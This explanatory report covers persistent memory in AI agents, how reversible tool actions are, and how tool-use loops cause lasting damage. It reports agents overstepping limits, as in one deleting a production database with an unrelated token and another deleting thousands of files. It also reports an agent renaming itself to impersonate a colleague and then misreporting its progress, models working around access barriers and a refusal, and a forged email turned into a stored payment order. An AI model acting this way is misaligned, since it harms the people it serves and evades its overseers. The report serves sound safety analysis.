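# Persistent memory and tool use in deployed AI agents: changes that are hard to trace or undo

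## How a deployed agent comes to carry its own state

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it change files, send messages, edit databases or spend money. Many agents on the market in 2026 also keep notes from one job to the next. Tools and notes together make an agent harder to maintain, because its behaviour can change after release even if nobody changes the model, and changing the model later does not undo everything the agent has done.

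### The model and the loop around it

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. Conversations don't change them, so any new information the model needs must be in the text it receives. The context window limits the size of that text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, defines this window as the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output.

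A tool call is a part of a model's output, written in an agreed format, that the surrounding software treats as a request to do something, such as run a shell command or search a mailbox. In the cycle described in ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the software builds a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model replies with an answer. OpenAI notes that a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. When the context window is nearly full, many agents replace the older part of the conversation with a summary.

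### Why a reset makes an agent easy to judge

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on what agents retain, calls an agent episodic if it discards everything when a task ends. The survey points out that this makes a safety argument much simpler. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is well behaved, and nobody needs to check what it did last week. A tester can run the agent on a thousand tasks and treat each as a fresh trial of the same system.

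Their contrasting term is the always-on agent, whose policy at time *t* depends on state it accumulated before *t*, beyond the current prompt or task. The name is a little misleading because the agent need not run continuously. An agent that wakes once a day and reads its old notes is always-on, while one that runs around the clock but wipes its state between requests is episodic. To check a real system, Ding and colleagues ask whether it keeps an identity across sessions or restarts, owns lasting state that it can change, and can use that state in later actions. The last condition excludes notes that nothing ever reads back.

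What a tester has to test now includes whatever the agent's memory store holds at the time. Two copies of the same agent become different systems once they have served different users, and a test run on an empty memory last month no longer covers either of them. Ding and colleagues therefore add an obligation that they call temporal accountability. An agent's records should let someone establish afterwards what information it held at a given moment and why it acted, and should let them find and repair any state that turns out to be bad. Brady (2026), writing as a builder, makes the same complaint in *Springdrift*, a report on an agent runtime that one operator used for 23 days. He writes that giving a session-bounded agent memory as an add-on "adds recall without accountability".

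### What an agent keeps, and where

Agents store facts, such as a user's city or the framework a project uses. They also store chronological records of the conversations, tool calls and results from past runs. Stored preferences look like facts, but the agent applies them as standing instructions. Agents can also save procedures they have learned, such as a script that worked once. An agent can run that script again, perhaps in a setting where it no longer fits.

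Most people would not call the other items on the list memory. Task lists record open commitments, so an agent can resume a job after a restart, even one that somebody has since cancelled. Permissions and credentials, such as the access tokens for a mail account, can remain after the consent for them has ended. Triggers set when the agent acts unprompted. All of these persist after a session ends and can shape or authorise what comes next, so Ding and colleagues prefer the wider term "persistent state". Brady's system has ten separate stores, including a narrative of each cycle, a set of facts that fade with time, past problems with their solutions and outcomes, planned tasks, and all email sent and received.

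Most of this state is stored in text files or databases. Agents commonly search a database by similarity. Software turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current question, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. A few research systems write experience into the model's weights instead. Where the state is stored greatly affects how easily it can be repaired. Anyone can delete a line from a file. An operator can edit individual entries in a similarity index, but can't restore the index to its condition on a given date without extra tooling. Weights are the hardest to repair because no row in them corresponds to a fact, so there is nothing specific to delete.

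### Four products of 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent remembers by writing plain text files in a workspace folder, and the model retains only what is saved to disk. USER.md holds the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. The software loads both files at the start of a session. The agent keeps running observations in dated daily notes, which it mostly retrieves through search.

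Text gets into these files in several ways. The agent takes notes as it works. Before the software condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent turn reminding the agent to save what matters. A scheduled background job called "dreaming", which is on by default, ranks recent notes, largely by how often they have proved useful and in how many different searches. A model then merges the highest-ranked ones into MEMORY.md. Triggers are stored separately. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, "remind me Friday" becomes a scheduled job at once, while "when the release comes up, mention the changelog" goes into a database that the software checks against every incoming message.

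Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of memory file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes "auto memory", which consists of build commands, debugging insights and preferences that it picked up from corrections. Auto memory is on by default, and the model chooses what to save. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the auto memory index file, whichever comes first. Anthropic says that both kinds of memory are context for the model and do not enforce anything. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to write a hook, a script that the software runs at a fixed point. OpenClaw carries a similar warning that memory can preserve the fact that an action needs approval but does not enforce policy.

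OpenAI has moved furthest from memory that depends on a user's request. When ChatGPT's memory appeared in April 2024, it relied on strong cues such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the present system, in which a background process draws on many conversations to revise what is stored about the user, without being asked. It can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" once the date has passed. The sources can include connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A user can read and correct a summary, but the summary may leave things out, and the list of sources below a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it.

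OpenAI is more cautious with its coding agent, Codex, which has memory off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in checked-in documentation. Users can also set Codex not to form memories from conversations that involved web searches or outside tools.

### What can be rolled back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's state at time *t* as a pair (*E*, *W*). The epistemic state *E* is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. Software can always roll it back by cutting the context off at an earlier point. The world state *W* consists of the changes the agent's actions have made to its environment, and how far those can be rolled back depends on the action. Deleting a newly created file restores what was there before. The paper uses a settled payment as its example of an action that cannot be reversed.

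Their model covers a single run, during which a user may change their mind. Memory that outlasts the run can belong to both *W* and *E*. A note on disk is part of *W* when the agent writes it, because creating a file is an action on the environment, and one that is easy to undo. The note becomes part of *E* when the software loads it into the next session. Cutting back the current context removes the agent's record of writing the note but doesn't delete the note itself. It therefore helps to track memory separately from *W* and *E*.

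The following example of a bookkeeping assistant at a small firm is invented, but each kind of memory write in it has a counterpart in the products above.

| Step | *E* (context) | Memory | *W* (outside world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant reads an email saying that a supplier, Halden Paper, has changed banks | The email's text enters | No change | No change |
| 2. It saves a note | The tool call and its confirmation enter | New line: "Halden Paper: new bank account ending 4471, per email of 3 March" | No change |
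| 3. The session ends | Empty | The note stays | No change |
| 4. A background job folds a month of notes into a summary | A separate run reads the notes, then its context goes too | New line: "Pay Halden Paper to account ending 4471" | No change |
| 5. Five weeks later an invoice arrives and a new session opens | The summary and the invoice enter together | No change | No change |
| 6. The assistant pays | The receipt enters | New line: "Halden invoice paid, account 4471" | The money leaves and the payment settles |

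Suppose the email was a forgery. Cutting back the context of step 6 removes a receipt. Deleting the March note leaves the summary, and deleting both leaves the payment record, from which the next background job could derive the account number again. Even clearing the memory completely would not bring back the money. Testing the model might not show anything wrong either, because if it is given the same invoice with an empty memory, it may well use the account printed on the invoice, or ask.

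Step 4 caused most of the damage. Ding and colleagues ask six questions of any stored item, and applying them to the summary line helps show why.

| Axis | Question | The line "Pay Halden Paper to account ending 4471" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | An outsider's email; nobody at the firm approved it |
| Scope | Which user, task, tool, period or group may use it? | Unstated, so any session that loads the summary |
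| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | Yes, if anyone thinks to look |
| Provenance | Which source, time and transformations produced it? | Gone: the summary dropped the email and the date |
| Recoverability | Can someone roll back what was derived from it and what it caused? | The text, yes; the payment, no |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | It began as evidence and now reads as an instruction |

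The last row is the easiest to miss. In March the store held a report that an email had made a claim. By April it held an order to pay, though no person had decided on the change. Ding and colleagues treat a stored item as a record with eight fields: its content, one field for each of the six axes, and a timestamp. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Of the 435 works they cover, 160 deal with mutability and 72 with authority, and only 27 offer any form of rollback.

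OpenClaw's designers tried to block this step. Every entry in the memory index has an origin label (owner, agent, untrusted or system) in a database column that the model cannot write to, and the dreaming job never promotes entries labeled untrusted or system. An email from a stranger should therefore stay out of MEMORY.md however often the agent looks it up. OpenClaw documents a gap in this protection, which works only if the tool that fetched the text marks it as coming from the network. If the assistant had read the same message from a local file, its note would have been treated as the agent's own work and could have been promoted.

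### The argument

The invoice case generalises into an argument with five premises.

1. A deployed agent's behaviour depends on its stored state as well as on its weights.
2. The agent writes much of that state itself, without anyone reviewing it first.
3. What it has stored shapes what it stores and does next.
4. Some of its actions have no inverse.
5. The available recovery tools restore only part of the state.

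Therefore, reverting the model to an earlier version, or testing it again, neither restores the deployed system nor vouches for it.

The first premise is true by definition of any always-on agent. The makers' documentation largely supports the second, if "first" is read strictly. OpenClaw and Claude Code both store memory as text that the owner can open and edit, and OpenClaw logs each consolidation for a person to read. People can therefore review memory afterwards, though they may not do so. A single settled payment is enough to establish the fourth premise.

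The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third and fifth. If stored notes changed behaviour only slightly, a fresh test of the model would be a fair guide to the deployed agent, and the conclusion would hardly matter in practice. Only experiments can settle how strong the influence is. The products differ on recovery. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents keeps a version of every change to a memory for 30 days or longer, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains how to roll back by fetching the old version and writing its content back. This restores the text of the memory but does not undo a message that the agent sent while the bad text was in force. OpenClaw has a command for forgetting selected sessions, but its *Memory provenance and deletion* cautions that the command does not erase everything the agent has seen or written.

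Testing the agent with a copy of its live memory is better than testing it with an empty store, and might have caught the bad line in the invoice case. But the results apply only to the system as it was when the operator made the copy, and the next background job may change it overnight.

Ding and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that rollback is rare because most agent state is disposable. If a stored preference is wrong, the user overwrites it, and a single owner who trusts the agent gains little from elaborate controls. They concede part of this and limit their claim to agents whose state both persists and has consequences. They think this is common, since working agents hold credentials, learned policies and lists of open tasks. The claim covers the assistant at the small firm, which has access to the bank account, but not one that remembers only a preference for short replies.

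## What it means for an agent's action to be reversible

An agent might restore a deleted file from a backup, cancel a booking for a fee, or withdraw a message that three people have already read. People call all of these undoing, but only the first restores the original state. Researchers in planning, databases and reinforcement learning studied such distinctions long before language models could call tools, and recent schemes for classifying agents' actions borrow from all three fields.

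### Returning to the earlier state

The strictest definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. In STRIPS, a simple formal language for planning problems, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). Taking the action removes the second set from the state and puts in the first:

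*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible when other actions can return the world to the original state. Their formal version refers to a set of states *S*. The action *a* is uniformly *S*-reversible if one sequence of actions π satisfies

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

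for every state *s* in *S* in which the agent can take *a*.

"Uniformly" means that the same sequence works from every starting point, which is a strict requirement. Suppose an action makes a document public and has no preconditions, so an agent can take it even when the document is already public. The document ends up public either way, and no single sequence can make it private in one case and leave it public in the other. Someone who knows the earlier setting can still pick the right step, so the action is reversible in a weaker sense. Undoing an action therefore generally requires a record of the earlier state as well as a suitable tool.

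If the document was private in every state in *S*, making it private again always undoes the action, so the action is uniformly reversible. A claim that an action is reversible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the states it covers.

The definition requires the restored state to match the original exactly, but only on the facts included in the model. If "three people have read the document" is not one of those facts, making the document private again counts as a perfect restoration. The definition also doesn't account for changes anyone else makes in the meantime.

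### Undoing by compensation

Database designers recognized early that restoring old values is safe only if nobody has acted on the new ones. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. To abort one, the database traditionally restores the old values from a log. It hides the new values until the transaction finishes so that nobody can act on them before then. Hiding them for days while a long job runs would block everyone else who needs the data.

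Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes it as a long transaction broken into smaller ones, between which other users' transactions can run. If the saga cannot finish, compensating transactions make up for the parts that have already completed.

Compensation is not guaranteed to restore the earlier state. Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and a counter of refused requests that reads 10. One customer books the last five seats. A second asks for three, and the system refuses, so the counter goes to 11. Then the first customer cancels. The flight is back to 95 reservations, but the counter still reads 11 and the second customer has no seats. Had the first customer never booked, the flight would have 98 reservations and the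 counter would read 10. They call a history "sound" if compensation leaves the database as it would have been without the cancelled transaction. This history is not sound, but they consider it acceptable.

Undoing an action by restoring the old values is often worse than compensating for it, because restoring them can also erase later changes. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, describe a shop whose system reserves an item for an order that later fails. If another order has reserved the same item meanwhile, resetting the stock count to its earlier value erases that second reservation. The system should instead add one to the current count. Other cases take more care. Suppose an employee earning $1,000 gets a mistaken 10% raise and then a legitimate $5 raise, bringing the salary to $1,105. Restoring the old salary loses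 the $5, and dividing by 1.1 gives $1,004.55. The correct salary is $1,005, and to calculate it the system needs a record that the 10% raise came to $100.

A compensating step can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such a step has its own permissions, dependencies and failures, and may not reverse every external consequence. *Mnemosyne* (2026), on repairing AI-generated workflows, uses "undo" only for actions with an exact inverse. In that paper, compensation adds a new entry to the history and leaves the original in place, as a bank statement lists both a charge and its refund.

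Zhai and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. An action is reversible if another action can exactly cancel its effect on the world. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but another action can leave the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive. They class actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, separately as idempotent. The name is confusing because "idempotent" normally describes any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, which includes deleting a file. A bigger problem is that somebody has to decide what "acceptable" and "prohibitive" mean.

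### Measuring how much an agent has closed off

Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred are both irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a measure that could tell them apart. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and they subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent disrupts its surroundings. The penalty rests on reachability:

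*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies π of E[γ^*N*]

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state *x* to state *y* under policy π, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. When γ = 1, *R* is the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y*. With a smaller γ, states that take longer to reach count for less.

Let *x* be the current state and *b* a baseline state for comparison. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all *n* possible states *s*:

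*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all four if both vases start intact. The table below gives the numbers for γ = 1 with the untouched room as the baseline, along with simple unreachability, 1 − *R*(*x*; *b*), which only measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

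| Current state | States the agent can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Under simple unreachability, an agent that has broken one vase receives no extra penalty for breaking the other. Relative reachability penalizes both breakages, but in this example each further vase adds half the penalty of the one before, because the formula counts states rather than vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about.

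The agent's total reward at each step is the task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much disruption matters. The agent may still take some irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. The experiments used simple agents trained in small grid worlds, one of which had a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the relative reachability agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and γ was just below 1, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to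 break. The agent did neither of these things when each state was compared with what would have happened if it had skipped only its latest action.

An office agent that restores everything to how it found it treats other people's changes as damage, which is the same mistake the agent with the sushi makes. The exact formula is of little direct use in an office because it compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

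### Five classes of tool call

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a scheme that operators can apply to real tools. It sorts calls by what the "principal" could put right if the call succeeded as requested. The principal is the actor whose authority and recovery tools are being assessed. The middle column below gives the paper's criteria, mostly in its own words. The examples are tools for Git, which keeps the version history of a software project, and for SQLite, a small database.

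| Class | Criterion | Example of a tool with this draft label |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | "No external state change within the declared effect boundary" | Reading rows from a SQLite database |
| R1, restorable | "Prior state is recorded, writable by the principal and unobserved outside its control" | Saving a commit in Git |
| R2, compensable | Some known second step leads to "an accepted equivalent state", at a limited cost that the principal can work out | Creating a SQLite table |
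| R3, hard to recover | "Recovery requires a human, outside process or unbounded effort"; also changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Unstaging changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | "Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that cannot be recalled or compensated" | Running a write command on a SQLite database |

The scheme classes a call by its worst effect and treats any call it does not recognise as R4. The scheme's registry labels 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these tools, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, the draft labels put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

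R1 is hard to reach because exact restoration requires three conditions. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, in an accessible version history or a copy made before the call. The principal must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can provide the necessary record without giving the agent the right to restore anything. Ding and colleagues attribute many irreversible effects to this lack of control, since payments and sent messages are held in systems that the agent does not own.

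### Hard cases

Once someone has read a message, deleting it doesn't erase what they know, even though the sender may have a full copy and the right to delete the original. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 for this reason. Zhai and colleagues instead count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface for supervising agents, likewise lists an erroneous notification followed by a cancellation message as "compensatable". Each view seems right for some emails. A correction mostly repairs a wrong meeting time but does almost nothing for a leaked salary list, so a single label for "send email" will be too strict or too lenient much of the time.

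Waghmare and Sufi had a test program edit a text file on an agent's behalf, then tested three ways to reverse the edit, including when a colleague had changed the file since. The first method restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file after the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the edited version and the current file, and tried to remove only the agent's change. They tested each method in four situations on four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. All four versions gave the same results.

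| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Method stops; file left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague changed the same line | Colleague's work lost | Method stops; file left as it is | Method stops; file left as it is |

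In the remaining case, the program could not save a copy first, so the call fell back to R4 and the program withheld the edit. This protects the colleague but recovers nothing, and a person still has to sort out the two edits.

The study then ran six real tools through 16 Git and SQLite scenarios, using two text samples for each, which gave 32 observations. A complete repeat gave identical results. In one scenario, the agent created a SQLite table with automatically numbered rows and then dropped it. The internal table SQLite had set up to keep count remained, though it was empty. The database was no longer exactly as before, which supports the R2 label, but the leftover table is unlikely to matter to anyone. In another scenario, someone else added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it. The database then matched its original state exactly, but that person's row was lost. Comparing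 only the states before and after would therefore flag the harmless leftover table and miss the lost row.

A Git commit saves a version of a project, and a merge combines two lines of work. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps small marker files that record what it is combining. The registry had labeled committing as R1 because the soft reset command can undo a commit, and in the ordinary case it did. When the agent committed during a pending merge, the soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the working files, but in both samples the marker files were gone, so Git no longer had a record that a merge was under way. The soft reset did worse when a colleague had committed after the agent. It went back one commit, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

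Korth and colleagues give the example of a shop that refunds returned goods. The original sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether a refund also reverses these depends on the shop's policy. Waghmare and Sufi add that having a refund function doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded. A refund therefore fits R2 only if somebody has worked out what will remain afterwards, such as a fee or a week without the money, and has accepted it. The payment to the forged Halden Paper account would not qualify, because the firm would have to ask its bank to try to recover the money, which is R3 at best.

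The test scenarios were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery. They used artificial files on a local machine and made later edits one at a time. The tests show that common undo commands can fail, but they don't estimate how often this happens in practice. They also use "exact" in a stated, limited sense. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows and ignored the database file's layout on disk, just as a planner compares only the facts on its list.

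### Why the same action can change class

The SQLite write tool is in R4 because each update becomes final before the tool returns, so a later rollback command has nothing to undo. But when the test program saved the old values first, it could restore the affected row, even after someone had edited a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the program's reverse command matched nothing and left the newer value in place. Whether the same update could be reversed therefore depended on whether the program had saved the old values and whether someone else had since changed that row.

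Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower a call's class to R1 if the software confirms, before the call runs, that a copy has been saved. A saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because it doesn't change what outsiders know.

Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the circumstances. In tests that closed a tab and reopened it with the browser's own command, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. The browsers were tested in different ways, so the difference between them may not come from the browsers alone, but no single reversibility class for "close tab" would have been right in all of these cases.

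A change can become harder to undo over time because other people build on it. Korth and colleagues observe that the effects of compensation depend on what happened between the original transaction and the attempt to undo it. If nobody has read the changed data, compensation is an ordinary undo. But cancelling a week-old reservation on a full flight may mean giving the seat to somebody on the waiting list. Backups also expire, so an operator who discovers a bad edit after two months may have nothing left to restore.

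*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and builds this dependence into a score between 0 and 1. A domain expert specifies in advance which tool undoes which, under what conditions and with what loss. An exact inverse scores *w*, the weight the expert gave it. An inverse that works only under a stated condition scores *w* if the current data meet that condition and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores *w*(1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee, and an irreversible effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the whole sequence to 0 even if every other step is perfectly reversible. *POLAR* calls the resulting recovery path a hypothesis because the system allows a call without first simulating the full state that would follow it.

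### Harm, permission and cost

A reversible action can still do a lot of harm. An agent that switches off a clinic's booking system can switch it back on an hour later and restore every setting, but patients will still have been unable to book during that hour. Irreversible actions are often fine, such as breaking eggs for an omelette or paying a correct invoice on time. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as a supplement to judgements of severity.

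Whether an action is reversible is also separate from whether the agent had permission to take it. The bookkeeping assistant was allowed to pay invoices, but that did not make the Halden payment recoverable. An agent may lack permission to edit a file that it could restore perfectly. Kang and colleagues warn that their score measures recoverability, not whether the user authorised the action. Approval gates, which pause an agent until a person agrees, can be triggered based on an action's class, but a person may still knowingly approve an R4 action.

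Under the planning definition, deleting a search index is reversible if the agent can rebuild it from the original documents, even if that takes four days of computing. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds a budget *k* to the definition, covering actions whose outcome is partly a matter of chance. An action is reversible within that budget only if every possible outcome can be undone using no more than *k*. If some outcome cannot be undone at all, no budget is enough. An operator can then ask whether an agent could undo an action for $50 or within an hour, which is usually more practical than asking whether it could be undone at all.

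### Is the classification just a matter of opinion?

Waghmare and Sufi published a test of their labels, in which Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed 58 of 68 draft labels at the two ends, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 across R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, one kept that label, 15 moved to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overrepresented difficult cases. Weighting the results by the registry's mix of tools would raise agreement to about 74%, but mostly because so many tools only read data.

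The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors, AI had helped to draft the registry, and he approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some of those suggestions were wrong. For example, a browser search tool was rated R0 even though it has an option to write the results to a file. The test therefore can't establish how accurate the registry is, or how well two careful people working separately would agree. It does give a reason to check the tool before relying on a draft R1 label, since the scheme suggests letting an agent take R1 actions first and notify someone afterwards.

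The paper attributes part of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. A reviewer who counts every notification that a change might trigger will rate it higher than one who looks only at the change. Reviewers may also differ over who may carry out the recovery, or whether to consider that the undo could fail. The paper responds to the objection by proposing that each label state its assumptions so that others can test them. A record should name the affected state, the actor's authority, the saved information, the recovery step and the conditions under which that step works. The paper's best evidence for this approach is the Git case, in which the registry claimed that a soft reset undoes a commit, but somebody ran one during a merge and found that the claim needed a condition.

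That reply works well for records and authority, which an engineer can test on a spare copy of the system. It works less well for the requirement that no outsider has seen the change, because the experiments kept outsiders away by design and a live company cannot. A test also cannot decide whether a leftover is acceptable, as R2 requires. The people who have to live with the leftover need to decide, preferably before the agent acts.

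## How tool-use loops cause lasting damage

An ordinary script usually stops when it meets an error its author did not plan for, but an agent usually keeps going. The model receives the error message as more text and often responds with another tool call. This persistence is much of what makes agents useful, since many errors have a safe and simple fix, but it can also lead an agent to delete a database after a login is rejected.

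### From an obstacle to a lasting change

The sequence starts when a tool returns an error, such as a refused password. The model writes a guess about the cause into the context, where it later reads the guess alongside things the agent has observed. Next the model looks for a way to remove the obstacle. An agent that can search files and run commands can use any password or access token it finds, whatever the owner created it for. It makes the call, and the tool reports success. That report confirms that the command ran, but not that the guess was right or that anybody wanted the change. Because the error has gone, the agent treats the result as progress.

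*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator, and instead of searching the directory for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and trimming its context would reverse neither.

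How readily a model looks for a way round an obstacle varies a lot with the model and the kind of obstacle. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts just after the model has hit a barrier it ought to respect in a workplace task, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The stakes in these runs were mostly low, and OpenAI left out safeguards that might have stopped some of the attempts. In another test, a second model had just refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get past that refusal in only 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to models being too eager to finish the task and treating actions as allowed unless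 somebody has clearly forbidden them, which a bare error message hardly does.

### Why people rarely step in

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they are watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

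Watching an agent helps when a run goes wrong gradually, because the user can interrupt it. But the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute may come back to finished work. Even a user who is watching can't interrupt a single call that takes effect immediately.

Repetition makes the damage worse, because one mistaken command can apply to thousands of items. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays a developer's report from September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At that average rate, a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files.

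### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives the date. The database was on a storage volume, in effect a rented disk, at the cloud host Railway.

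Almost everything known about the agent's run comes from Crane, the company's founder. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he writes that the agent was working on a routine task, which he doesn't specify, in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes.

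The agent then sent a single request to delete one volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send instructions to the host. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production or staging. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The two accounts agree on the request and its immediate effect but differ on some of the surrounding facts.

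| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token can do everything, and users cannot narrow it | Narrower tokens existed; this one had access to the whole account, and the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API, although deletions from the dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
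| The backups | Railway kept them on the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable; Railway also kept disaster copies at another site |

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Abdelwahab doesn't dispute this. PocketOS could not reach any data that survived inside Railway, and the newest copy it could restore itself was three months old.

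The rental firms therefore opened on Saturday without records of the customers who were arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients who no longer had accounts in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

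Press reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* describes a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent months of data. Both match Crane's first post, which later events made outdated. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces a message from 27 April in which Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Both companies therefore say that Railway recovered the database, but only Railway says that it recovered all the data.

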